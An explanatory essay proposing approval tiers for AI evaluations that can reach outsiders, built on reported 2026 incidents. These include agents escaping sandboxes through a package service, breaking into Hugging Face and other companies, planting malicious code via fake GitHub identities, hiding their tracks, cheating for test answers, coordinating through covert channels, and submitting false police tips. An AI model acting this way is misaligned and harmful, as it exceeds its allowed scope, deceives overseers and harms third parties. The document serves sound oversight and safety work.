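# Authorising and Reviewing AI Evaluations That Affect Third Parties

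## How AI evaluations come to affect outsiders

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In the simplest kind, a model answers questions and someone grades the answers. In an agent evaluation, the tester connects the model to tools such as a command line or a web browser and sets it a goal, and the model then takes a series of actions without a person choosing each step. A model with such tools is called an agent, and one execution of the test is called a run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that the agent had worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each of seven runs that ended in break-ins at outside organisations.

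A run takes place in an evaluation environment, which consists of the computers, the network and the simulated targets. Tests of hacking ability commonly use a cyber range, which is a mock network laid out like a real organisation's, and a capture-the-flag task, in which the agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. A run also has a scope, which defines the targets, actions, data and period it may cover. The environment may let an agent reach things that the scope does not permit it to touch, as happened in the incidents of 2026.

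Four parties can be involved in an evaluation. The developer built the model. The evaluator runs the test, and may be the developer, a contractor, a university or a government institute. Sometimes a separate supplier builds the environment. The affected party is a person or organisation outside the evaluation whose systems, data, time or interests it affects. In the cases below, only the affected party had not agreed to anything.

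Developers protect the models they release by training them to refuse some requests, adding classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous activity), and monitoring use. They remove some of these protections when testing hacking ability, because a test with every filter in place would largely measure the filters. Developers need to know what the model can do without the filters to decide how strong they should be at release. Outside evaluators also remove protections, with the developer's consent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wants test conditions close to those of a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* gives this as the reason for also leaving internet access open.

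Developers vary in how much protection they remove. The Claude models in Anthropic's own cases below ran without classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept their safety training, whereas OpenAI also reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that this practice is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." That condition is hard to meet for a new model, because developers test before release to find out what the model can do, and so have to build the containment before they know how strong it needs to be.

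An evaluation can affect outsiders by three routes. The evaluator may deliberately give the agent live internet access, or may leave access open by mistake, believing the environment is sealed. The agent may also find a way out of an environment that was closed to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws part of this distinction by separating access that a misconfiguration opened in a contractor's environment from access that AISI gave deliberately. The distinction matters because a different decision went wrong in each case, so a check that would have prevented one could easily have missed another.

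### Access granted on purpose

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare the new range with the existing one. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked on virtual machines that kept them apart from AISI's other systems. AISI left their internet access open, partly so that they could download the tools they needed, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

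Most runs went as AISI intended. In 10 others, AISI later counted 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI cautions against treating them as 19 separate incidents, since most belonged to one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

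That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and review code. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, to approve its contribution. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to people directly, some with harmful code attached. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the notes and reused the accounts it had left behind.

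The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect and that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. AISI was assessing its own test, and says it intends to have METR, an independent evaluation organisation, review the incident. Its finding also depends on a fairly strict definition of harm. A maintainer had to deal with people who did not exist, GitHub confirmed breaches of its terms of service and helped to remove what the agent had left, and strangers received messages meant to deceive them. People who had no part in the test lost time and trust, even if their systems were not damaged.

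AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox (the isolated machines on which it ran) or attacked AISI's own systems. The agents did exceed the scope of their tasks, which had been loosely defined. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear with earlier models that this instruction was needed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within its limits. AISI does not think the faulty prompt fully explains the behaviour, since in some runs the agent acted the same way when it had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

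AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." Someone had therefore decided to give agents live access, and reviewing that decision could have changed the outcome. AISI now says that evaluators should have to justify internet access each time.

### Access left open by mistake

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident described next, Anthropic began searching its records for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been offline. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, in six runs, all involving the environment of a contractor, Irregular. Irregular builds and helps to run cybersecurity evaluations for Anthropic. In each incident, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access.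 The machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew they were.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm that Anthropic reported in July. Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that also belonged to an active website. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the fictional company and attacked the real one instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

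In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had not chosen this company as a target or come across its name beforehand, and anyone who installed the package could have been in the same position. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. The model then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

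In August, while assembling material for an investigation by METR, Anthropic noticed that the July search had missed a set of transcripts. Among them it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after being unable to abort its task. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. The total is now four incidents in seven runs, all in evaluations from the same supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes from this that the fault lay in the supply chain for evaluations, and cites the outlet's earlier report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor." If that count, which rests on trade-press reporting, is right, at least two laboratories besides Anthropic had the same kind of trouble.

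In July Anthropic took a similar view, describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had been told something false and had, "arguably reasonably," treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic partly withdrew this in the later assessment, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's written reasoning.

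The change of mind came largely from reruns, in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had welcomed in July, may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope, because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

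Both explanations can be true. Anthropic still thinks that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and that seems right. Both companies assumed there was a network boundary, and neither checked it carefully enough. But the prompts also lacked a second safeguard, because none of the four said which systems were in scope. A model that reached the real internet therefore had no written limit to follow, and the results with Opus 4.7 suggest that such a limit would have had some effect on at least some models.

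Anthropic's account is the only source on how these cases harmed outsiders, because it has not named the organisations. It had reached two of them by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusions on its own.

### An agent that defeats its isolation

In the third case, the affected party, Hugging Face, was the first to disclose the incident. On July 16, 2026, the company, which runs a platform for hosting AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. It did not know which model was behind the attack, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) stated that the agents were its own and had been undergoing an evaluation at the time.

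The evaluation was ExploitGym, a standard set of difficult hacking tasks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable internal research model, with reduced refusals and without the production classifiers. OpenAI had not given them internet access. The environment had one narrow opening, an in-house service for installing software packages. The agents got out through it by exploiting a flaw that the software's vendor did not yet know about, then looked for the answers to the test.

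OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account published in August, traces the incident back to May. While the internal model was being trained, agents that were supposed to work alone had begun leaving one another messages through the package service and had also used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. When agent activity knocked the service out in early July, the people leading the response did not yet understand the significance of what the team had seen, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations. By July 8 the agents had regained both the message channel and internet access. On July 9 one of them took control of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed over the next few days.

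OpenAI says agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face gave a shorter but consistent account before it knew who was responsible, reporting unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. It had not yet determined whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

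The cleanup was itself a harm to Hugging Face, which rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens. The agents that attacked it had been running with their safety filters off, but when its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

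As far as OpenAI could reconstruct, the agents broke in to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message channel. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but reasoned that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. AISI's agents had also been working on tasks that were very hard or seemed impossible, and two of Anthropic's incidents began when a model could not reach its intended target. Evaluators can look for this kind of difficulty in advance, and it seems to matter on all three routes.

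In this case, the technical isolation itself failed. OpenAI had taken the precaution missing from Irregular's environment and had not allowed the open access that AISI did, but its agents still reached outsiders. METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, have separately examined the models' behaviour. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the incident. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

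### The other cases

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a further group of incidents, in which models had interacted with real websites in ways it had not intended. It found them after widening its review to tests in which it deliberately enables internet access so that Claude can work on real-world tasks. Most of these incidents, unlike those above, involved no break-in at a company. The details here come mainly from press reports and statements by the agencies concerned.

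The false police tip is the best documented of these cases. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" on July 18 when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the page's form with an invented sighting and submitted it. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. This may not have been an evaluation in the strict sense, since producing example tasks may be a step towards training or testing a model and need not measure anything. The table below includes it because Anthropic described it to the police as an automated testing process.

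The US State Department separately confirmed 20 visa applications. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a spokesman as saying that all were incomplete and that the department processed none. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, earlier than any other case here, and one to May 2026. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* offers a likely explanation. It describes an unreleased model whose task was to fill in a practice government form. When the practice version failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form on the real website, several times in one evaluation. Anthropic has not named the agency, so the link to the visa applications remains a guess.

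Among the smaller cases, Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) mentions data that models obtained without paying the usual fee. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on August 4 that a second independent testing organisation had come forward on the same day as AISI, and that between them the two had found some successful attempts on third-party systems.

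| Evaluator and case | Route | Affected party | Known harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications, August 2025 and May 2026 | Probably access granted on purpose | US State Department | Incomplete applications, none processed; no system hacked | State Department statements in NDTV Profit and PJ Media |
| Anthropic: false homicide tip, July 2026 | Access granted on purpose | Philadelphia Police Department | A false report, which ended up as spam; no sign of access to police systems | Police statement and Anthropic's report, in The Pulse of NH and Geo News |
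| Anthropic: real government form in place of a practice form (possibly the visa case) | Probably access granted on purpose | Unnamed government agency | Unwanted submissions; "minimal real-world impact," according to Anthropic | Press account in Mint |
| Anthropic: map data that a model retrieved around a restriction | Probably access granted on purpose | Unnamed local government | Use of a public site against its restrictions | Press account in Mint |
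| Anthropic: paid data without payment (two cases); a flaw that opened up a university's tool | Unclear | Unnamed data providers and a university | Data and services used without the normal conditions | Press account in Geo News |
| OpenAI: a few accounts entered during evaluations other than ExploitGym | Unclear | Account holders on public services | No broader impact found | Statement by OpenAI |
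| Second testing organisation, July 2026 | Unclear | Third-party systems | Attempted compromises, with an unclear share of successes | Press account in Axios |

The table omits one well-known case, in which OpenAI apologised in September 2026 after an AI agent hacked an Australian health data portal. Geo News mentions the apology but does not say whether the agent was under evaluation, in training or in ordinary use, so the case cannot count as evidence about evaluations.

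The harm in the table is mostly slight, and Anthropic is probably right to rank these cases below the break-ins. But they widen the problem, because a model needs no hacking skill to fill in a form, and an evaluator who expects outside risk only in cybersecurity tests would not have looked for it in a test of everyday office tasks. The police objected less to the damage than to the fact that a company's tests could affect "city systems without the city's knowledge."

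### Approval and authority

Someone had approved each of the main tests. AISI's arrangement with the developers let it turn off their filters. Anthropic had engaged Irregular to supply evaluation environments. OpenAI was testing its own models on its own machines. None of these arrangements included the maintainer on GitHub, the 15 systems that ran the package from PyPI, Modal's customer or Hugging Face, and it is not obvious that any of them could have. One of OpenAI's agents noted in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized," but the intrusion continued. In October, the White House described Anthropic's cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems."

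A developer may approve a test of its own model. It can choose the task, the filters to remove and the number of runs, or let an evaluator it trusts make those choices. But this gives it no authority over anyone else's system. Who can give that authority, and for which evaluations should someone have to request it before the first run?

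## Deciding which evaluations need authorisation

Many evaluations pose no realistic risk to outsiders, and an outside body that had to approve all of them would spend most of its time on harmless tests. Evaluators therefore need a quick way to pick out the rest. Five questions would do most of the work, and an evaluator should be able to answer all of them before the first run:

1. Can the run reach a live system or a real person?
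2. What could the agent do there?
3. Which safeguards are off?
4. How many runs does the evaluator plan?
5. Could harm spread, or prove irreversible?

Each of the five questions has some basis in published proposals, although most of those proposals concern agents that companies already use in their work. The combination of questions, the four tiers below and the level of approval for each tier are a synthesis that nobody has tried in practice.

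### The screening questions

Evaluators should test the connection to find out what an evaluation can reach, since Anthropic and Irregular both believed their environment was offline. Raftari (2026) writes in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a proposal based on this year's incidents, that "'No internet access' is not a control." Raftari recommends checking connections, credentials and outside names before and during every run, and looking for fictional targets that share a name with a real organisation. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a set of free tools for isolating agents under test, includes a protocol that grades isolation by which tools an agent can use, how well the host machine is protected and what network access the agent has.

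Indirect routes to the internet count as well. OpenAI's agents had no internet connection of their own, but they could use a service that installed software packages. In a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a list of permitted sites meant for package maintenance allowed access to GitHub, and the model fetched the answers from there, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. An evaluator who wrote "no internet access" on a screening form would have been wrong in both cases.

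The actions an agent can take matter as much as the systems it can reach. Reading a public page is usually harmless, but submitting a form, sending a message, logging in, spending money or publishing code can affect someone. The levels in *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for rating company agents, follow a similar line. They run from an agent in a sandbox, through agents that only retrieve information or prepare actions for a person to approve, up to agents that carry out approved workflows by themselves. Even reading can disclose information. Many of AISI's evaluations depend on outside services that it does not control, and it warns that an agent can put sensitive information into its requests to them. Reviewers also need to consider tools in combination because, as Raftari points out, several tools that each look acceptable may together give the agent a way out.

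Switching safeguards off removes protection that might have worked. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. The evaluator should also name the model and repeat the screening for each new one. In Anthropic's simulated version of a faulty hacking task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these results carry over to the real world, but the gap is wide enough to justify screening each model separately.

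The number of runs matters because each run is another chance for something to go wrong. Raftari would also require approval for large reasoning budgets and for agents working in parallel, because both let agents search more widely, and parallel agents may also coordinate.

The most developed proposal on irreversible harm comes from finance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) sorts agents by the number of steps between human checks, whether anyone can reverse their actions, and how much they can reach when something fails. It mainly argues that monitoring and repair cannot be enough where harm is both irreversible and too large for the organisation to accept. In that case, it recommends either withholding the permission from the agent or sending the action through a separate channel with its own authorisation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification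 Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scoring rubric for agents that companies build for themselves, also covers the spread of harm, with separate scores for reach into third-party systems and for chains of actions with domino effects. The effects of the malicious package that Mythos 5 published were irreversible and spread to other systems, since removing the package from PyPI did not undo them on systems that had already run it.

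### Four tiers

An evaluation's reach and the actions open to the agent place it in one of four tiers.

| Tier | What the agent can reach and do | Approval before the first run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verified isolation | Tests of the environment find no route to a live system or person | A named person at the evaluator |
| 2. Restricted connection | The agent can read from live services, or use an intermediary that fetches things for it, but cannot otherwise act on them | A reviewer at the evaluator who does not work on the test |
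| 3. Ability to act | The agent could send, submit, log in, publish or run code on a live system, although the task does not require it | A body outside the evaluator and the developer |
| 4. Deliberate action | The task itself requires action on live systems or people outside the evaluation | An outside body, plus permission from those affected where the evaluator can obtain it |

The remaining answers move a tier 1 or tier 2 evaluation up by one tier if they show that safeguards are off, that harm could spread or be irreversible, or that the plan involves far more runs or parallel agents than the evaluator has tried in that environment before. Tier 3 and 4 evaluations already go to an outside body, which can consider the same answers when it sets conditions. If the evaluator cannot verify the isolation, it should treat the connection as open.

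The idea that scrutiny should increase with risk is well established. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a framework for deployed agents, reserves its strictest requirements for uses such as infrastructure control. These requirements include independent testing, a regulator's approval where the law provides for it, and a person who can intervene before harm becomes irreversible. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has published a matrix of risks, severity levels and controls for the related problem of giving outside evaluators access to developers' models. Under AISI's toolkit, senior responsible owners and technical leads decide the level of isolation together, case by case, which is roughly the approval that tier 2 would need.

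The line between tiers 2 and 3 is a matter of judgement. It falls there because from tier 3 upwards the agent could act on people who had no say in the test, while the evaluator and developer benefit.

AISI's July evaluation, which had open internet access, would have been in tier 3. So would OpenAI's, which had a restricted connection and safeguards turned off. Irregular's environment would have been placed in tier 2 based on its written description, then in tier 3 once someone had tested the connection. This is weak evidence for the tiers, because anyone designing a screen after the incidents would make sure it caught them.

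### What the incident rates can show

An event here is a run in which an agent took unauthorised action against a real outside system or person. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of being an event, the chance of at least one event in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the counts from AISI and Anthropic.

| Runs | Runs with an event | Rate per run | Chance of at least one event |
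|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 82% in 20 runs |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 99% in 20 runs |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 44% in 20 runs |
| Anthropic, July review | 6 of 141,006 | about 1 in 23,500 | 35% in 10,000 runs |

Anthropic's rate is about 1,900 times lower than AISI's overall rate, but a developer that runs thousands of tests would still have a substantial chance of an event. The number of runs is therefore relevant to the screen even when the rate per run is low.

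Neither rate predicts what would happen in another evaluation, because the conditions were so different. AISI gave its agents live internet access, whereas most of the environments Anthropic uses to test hacking have none. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, suggests reading the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI events as three distinct failures rather than one escalating series. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a study of how to contain such evaluations, likewise concludes that the OpenAI and Anthropic records do not establish a recurrence rate. Even within AISI's test, the overall rate of 8.2% is not the rate for either of the two models that caused the events.

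The affected runs were also clustered, with four of Anthropic's six attacking the same company in the same exercise. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, which lowers the chance of at least one in 10,000 runs from 35% to 19%. Agents at AISI and OpenAI also left accounts or messages that other runs picked up. When runs influence one another like this, the formula tends to overstate the chance of any event, but once one happens, more are likely to follow than the formula assumes.

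Finally, the count includes only events that somebody detects and reports. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar says that the earliest incident Anthropic had described to him by then went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's July search missed a fourth incident. Google did not at first disclose that its Gemini model had entered three organisations' systems during a test in May, according to press reports that Raftari cites.

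The total number of runs can also be misleading. Dividing the seven affected runs now known by the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search gives about 1 in 69 million. This figure is so small mainly because the search included training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking.

An evaluator who has seen no events cannot conclude that the rate is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which *n* trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no events, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

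By this rule, establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean, independent runs. If the true rate were at that bound, another 10,000 runs would still have a 63% chance of producing at least one event. Even if all 122 of AISI's runs had been clean, the bound would have been about 2.5% per run, and at that rate the chance of an event in the next 20 runs is nearly 40%. The five other models in that test had no events in their 44 combined runs, but this only puts the bound at about 7%.

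In practice the evaluator would need more runs than the rule gives. If its review catches only three in every four events, it needs 40,000 runs instead of 30,000. If the runs come in batches of 100 that share a network and succeed or fail together, 30,000 runs amount to only 300 independent observations, and the bound rises to 1%. The count also has to start again for each new model. A clean record should therefore not be enough to move an evaluation down a tier. Testing the isolation directly is quicker and more informative.

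### The cost of delay

Developers test models before release partly to decide which safeguards to add, so a slow approval process could make people less safe. A long approval queue could also prevent government evaluators from testing a model before release, just as a developer's refusal can. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern inside the institute. Tighter controls may also make a test less informative. Raftari accepts this and says that evidence that controls suppress valid measurements would be a reason to revise or reject those controls.

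The tiers address part of this objection, since only tiers 3 and 4 need outside approval and one approval can cover a whole series of runs. Anthropic's wider search gives a rough idea of how much would be exempt from outside review. The first scan of its 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. That share may be higher for evaluations alone, and is probably much higher at AISI because so many of its tests use outside services.

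Incidents also cause delays. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" after its July disclosures, and Axios reported a pause of similar length for some higher-risk training. A review of a few days would be justified if it prevented one such pause, though nobody knows how often it would. OpenAI said it would review its third-party testing procedures to focus on higher-risk evaluations, according to CyberScoop.

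The objection is strongest for hacking tests that need a restricted connection and have their safeguards off, because these move up to tier 3 and are among the tests that developers most need. Evaluators could often avoid the wait by installing the tools in advance and cutting the connection. When a test cannot work without a connection, the delay is a real drawback, but it seems fair to ask an evaluator to accept it when they are taking risks on other people's behalf.

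### Three test cases

Suppose an evaluator plans 500 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise with the classifiers off. It has installed every tool in advance, uses invented credentials, and has checked that nothing in the environment, including any shared service, can reach the internet. The exercise would be in tier 1, but turning off the classifiers moves it to tier 2. A colleague from outside the test team can approve it, possibly on the same day. If the evaluator has only a contractor's assurance that the environment is offline, the exercise belongs in tier 3 until somebody checks.

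In a second test, an agent fills in a practice form on the evaluator's own server, using a browser that can open any website. The test belongs in tier 3 because the agent could submit a real form, as Anthropic's models have done, even though all the safeguards are on and the task involves no hacking. Telling the agent not to submit real forms would leave the tier unchanged, since an instruction does not prevent the action. The test drops to tier 2 if the evaluator blocks submissions to every outside site, and to tier 1 if the evaluator blocks all access to those sites and verifies the block.

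A test in which an agent emails strangers belongs in tier 4, even if it runs only once with every safeguard on. The incident rates are irrelevant because the task itself is to contact outsiders, and nobody can undo an email once the recipient has read it. Using simulated recipients in an isolated environment would bring the test down to tier 1 but make it somewhat less realistic. Using volunteers would keep it in tier 4, but they could agree beforehand, which strangers can't do because the evaluator would have to contact them to ask.

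## Getting permission from those who may be affected

A tier 4 evaluation needs approval from an outside body and, where the evaluator can obtain it, permission from those affected. The committee or agency that approves a test judges whether it is worth its risks and whether the evaluator has prepared properly. An owner who permits the test decides what may happen to their own system, and can refuse without a good reason. Even a careful committee can't make that decision for the owner. The owner's permission can't replace approval either, because an owner might agree to a test that endangers somebody else.

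The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* treats a person's access to a program or data as unauthorised unless they are entitled to control that kind of access or have consent from someone who is. Nobody at OpenAI was entitled to control access to Hugging Face's servers, so approving the ExploitGym test could not have authorised the break-in. Consent under the Act is also specific to a person and a kind of access. A company that hires a consultant to test its website has not agreed to let another evaluator run an agent on its payroll system.

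### Authorisation and intent in computer-access law

Lack of authorisation is not enough for an offence. A prosecutor also has to prove something about the defendant's state of mind.

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to do something with the intention of gaining access that they know is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The person need not have a particular computer in mind, so an evaluator who told an agent to break into whatever it could find could not argue in defence that the agent chose the target. Section 3, with a maximum of ten years, covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, a program or data. The person must know that the act is unauthorised but need only be reckless about the damage. Doing an act includes causing one to be done, which might cover acts done through an agent.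 Both sections apply to an evaluator working in the UK wherever the target is, and to one working abroad if the target is in the UK.

The American equivalent is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) summarises its main offences, which include intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, intentionally causing damage by knowingly sending code, and recklessly causing damage through intentional unauthorised access. Victims can also sue, but a civil claim requires, among other things, losses of at least $5,000 within a year (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

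### Why unplanned access is a hard case

OpenAI's staff started the run intending its agents to attack the targets in the exercise, which OpenAI was entitled to allow. The agents themselves chose to enter Hugging Face, a real target, but an agent is not a legal person and cannot commit an offence. To convict anyone, a prosecutor would have to connect the staff's decision to start the run with a choice they did not make or know about. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers that a human who knowingly did the same things would have committed a crime, but that the question is harder when an agent does them.

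Recklessness alone may not be enough for an offence when a company's AI agent accesses an outside computer. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it with some connection to outside networks. But in the American offence they rely on, the recklessness concerns the damage, and the access still has to be intentional. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) makes a similar point about section 3 of the UK Act, which does not seem to apply if the human did not know that the agent would act against an outside computer. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap in UK law, since it may not be an offence to release a harmful system recklessly or negligently. These are law firms' opinions, all written within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure.

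The precedents do not fill the gap. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why nobody has charged OpenAI and how the case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. Cohen and colleagues also cite this case, along with one in which a carmaker's remote software update allegedly damaged a customer's car. But Morris wrote his program to spread to other people's computers, and the carmaker deliberately sent its update to the car. OpenAI says it neither instructed nor foresaw the intrusion into Hugging Face. If that is right, its case differs from both on the most important point, which is whether anyone intended to enter the computers.

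One appeal court has ruled on an agent's access to a website, though not in an evaluation. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent used customers' Amazon accounts at their request. In a ruling at a preliminary stage of the case, on August 4, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. As Cooley explains, the agent's instructions passed through the customer's own machine, and the court left open whether the result would change for an agent that was more autonomous or communicated more directly with the website. The ruling would probably help an evaluator less than it helped Perplexity, though a prosecutor would still have to prove intent. In most evaluations there is no customer in between, and the evaluator both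 sets the task and runs the machines that connect to the target.

Associated Press' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that former prosecutors disagree about whether AI companies could be prosecuted. Michael Zweiback, who led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior official there, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to call the companies' conduct intentional. By September 27 the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation, and its director had suggested that it would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. An executive order of June 2026 directs prosecutors to prioritize illegal access that uses AI, but it can't change what they have to prove.

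Civil claims avoid some of these difficulties. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that suits would most likely be for negligence, and a claimant would have to show that a laboratory failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. HSF Kramer adds that an employer can be liable for an employee's unlawful acts that it didn't know about, but that nobody has tested whether this extends to AI agents.

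California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance rather than computer crime, and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable." It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

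It is uncertain whether anyone can be punished for an agent's unplanned access, but that does not amount to permission, and nobody in these disputes argues that Hugging Face had agreed to the access. An evaluator who plans to send an agent into a particular outside system without consent is in a much weaker position, because the intent is clear.

### What a penetration tester asks permission for

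Penetration testing is the closest existing practice. An owner hires people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, which would be a crime without the owner's written permission. A commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, lists the usual terms as targets, exclusions, credentials, stop conditions, notice if the tester comes across production data, and rules for keeping and destroying evidence. The parties normally also agree on dates and emergency contacts, and get consent from any company that hosts the systems.

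The targets should be listed as specific addresses, accounts and applications that the evaluator has confirmed belong to the company giving consent. A company name isn't enough, since Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real one. Exclusions matter more for an agent than for a human tester, because a professional who reached an unlisted system would normally stop and ask, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was in scope. It is therefore safest to exclude everything not on the list and set up the network to block it.

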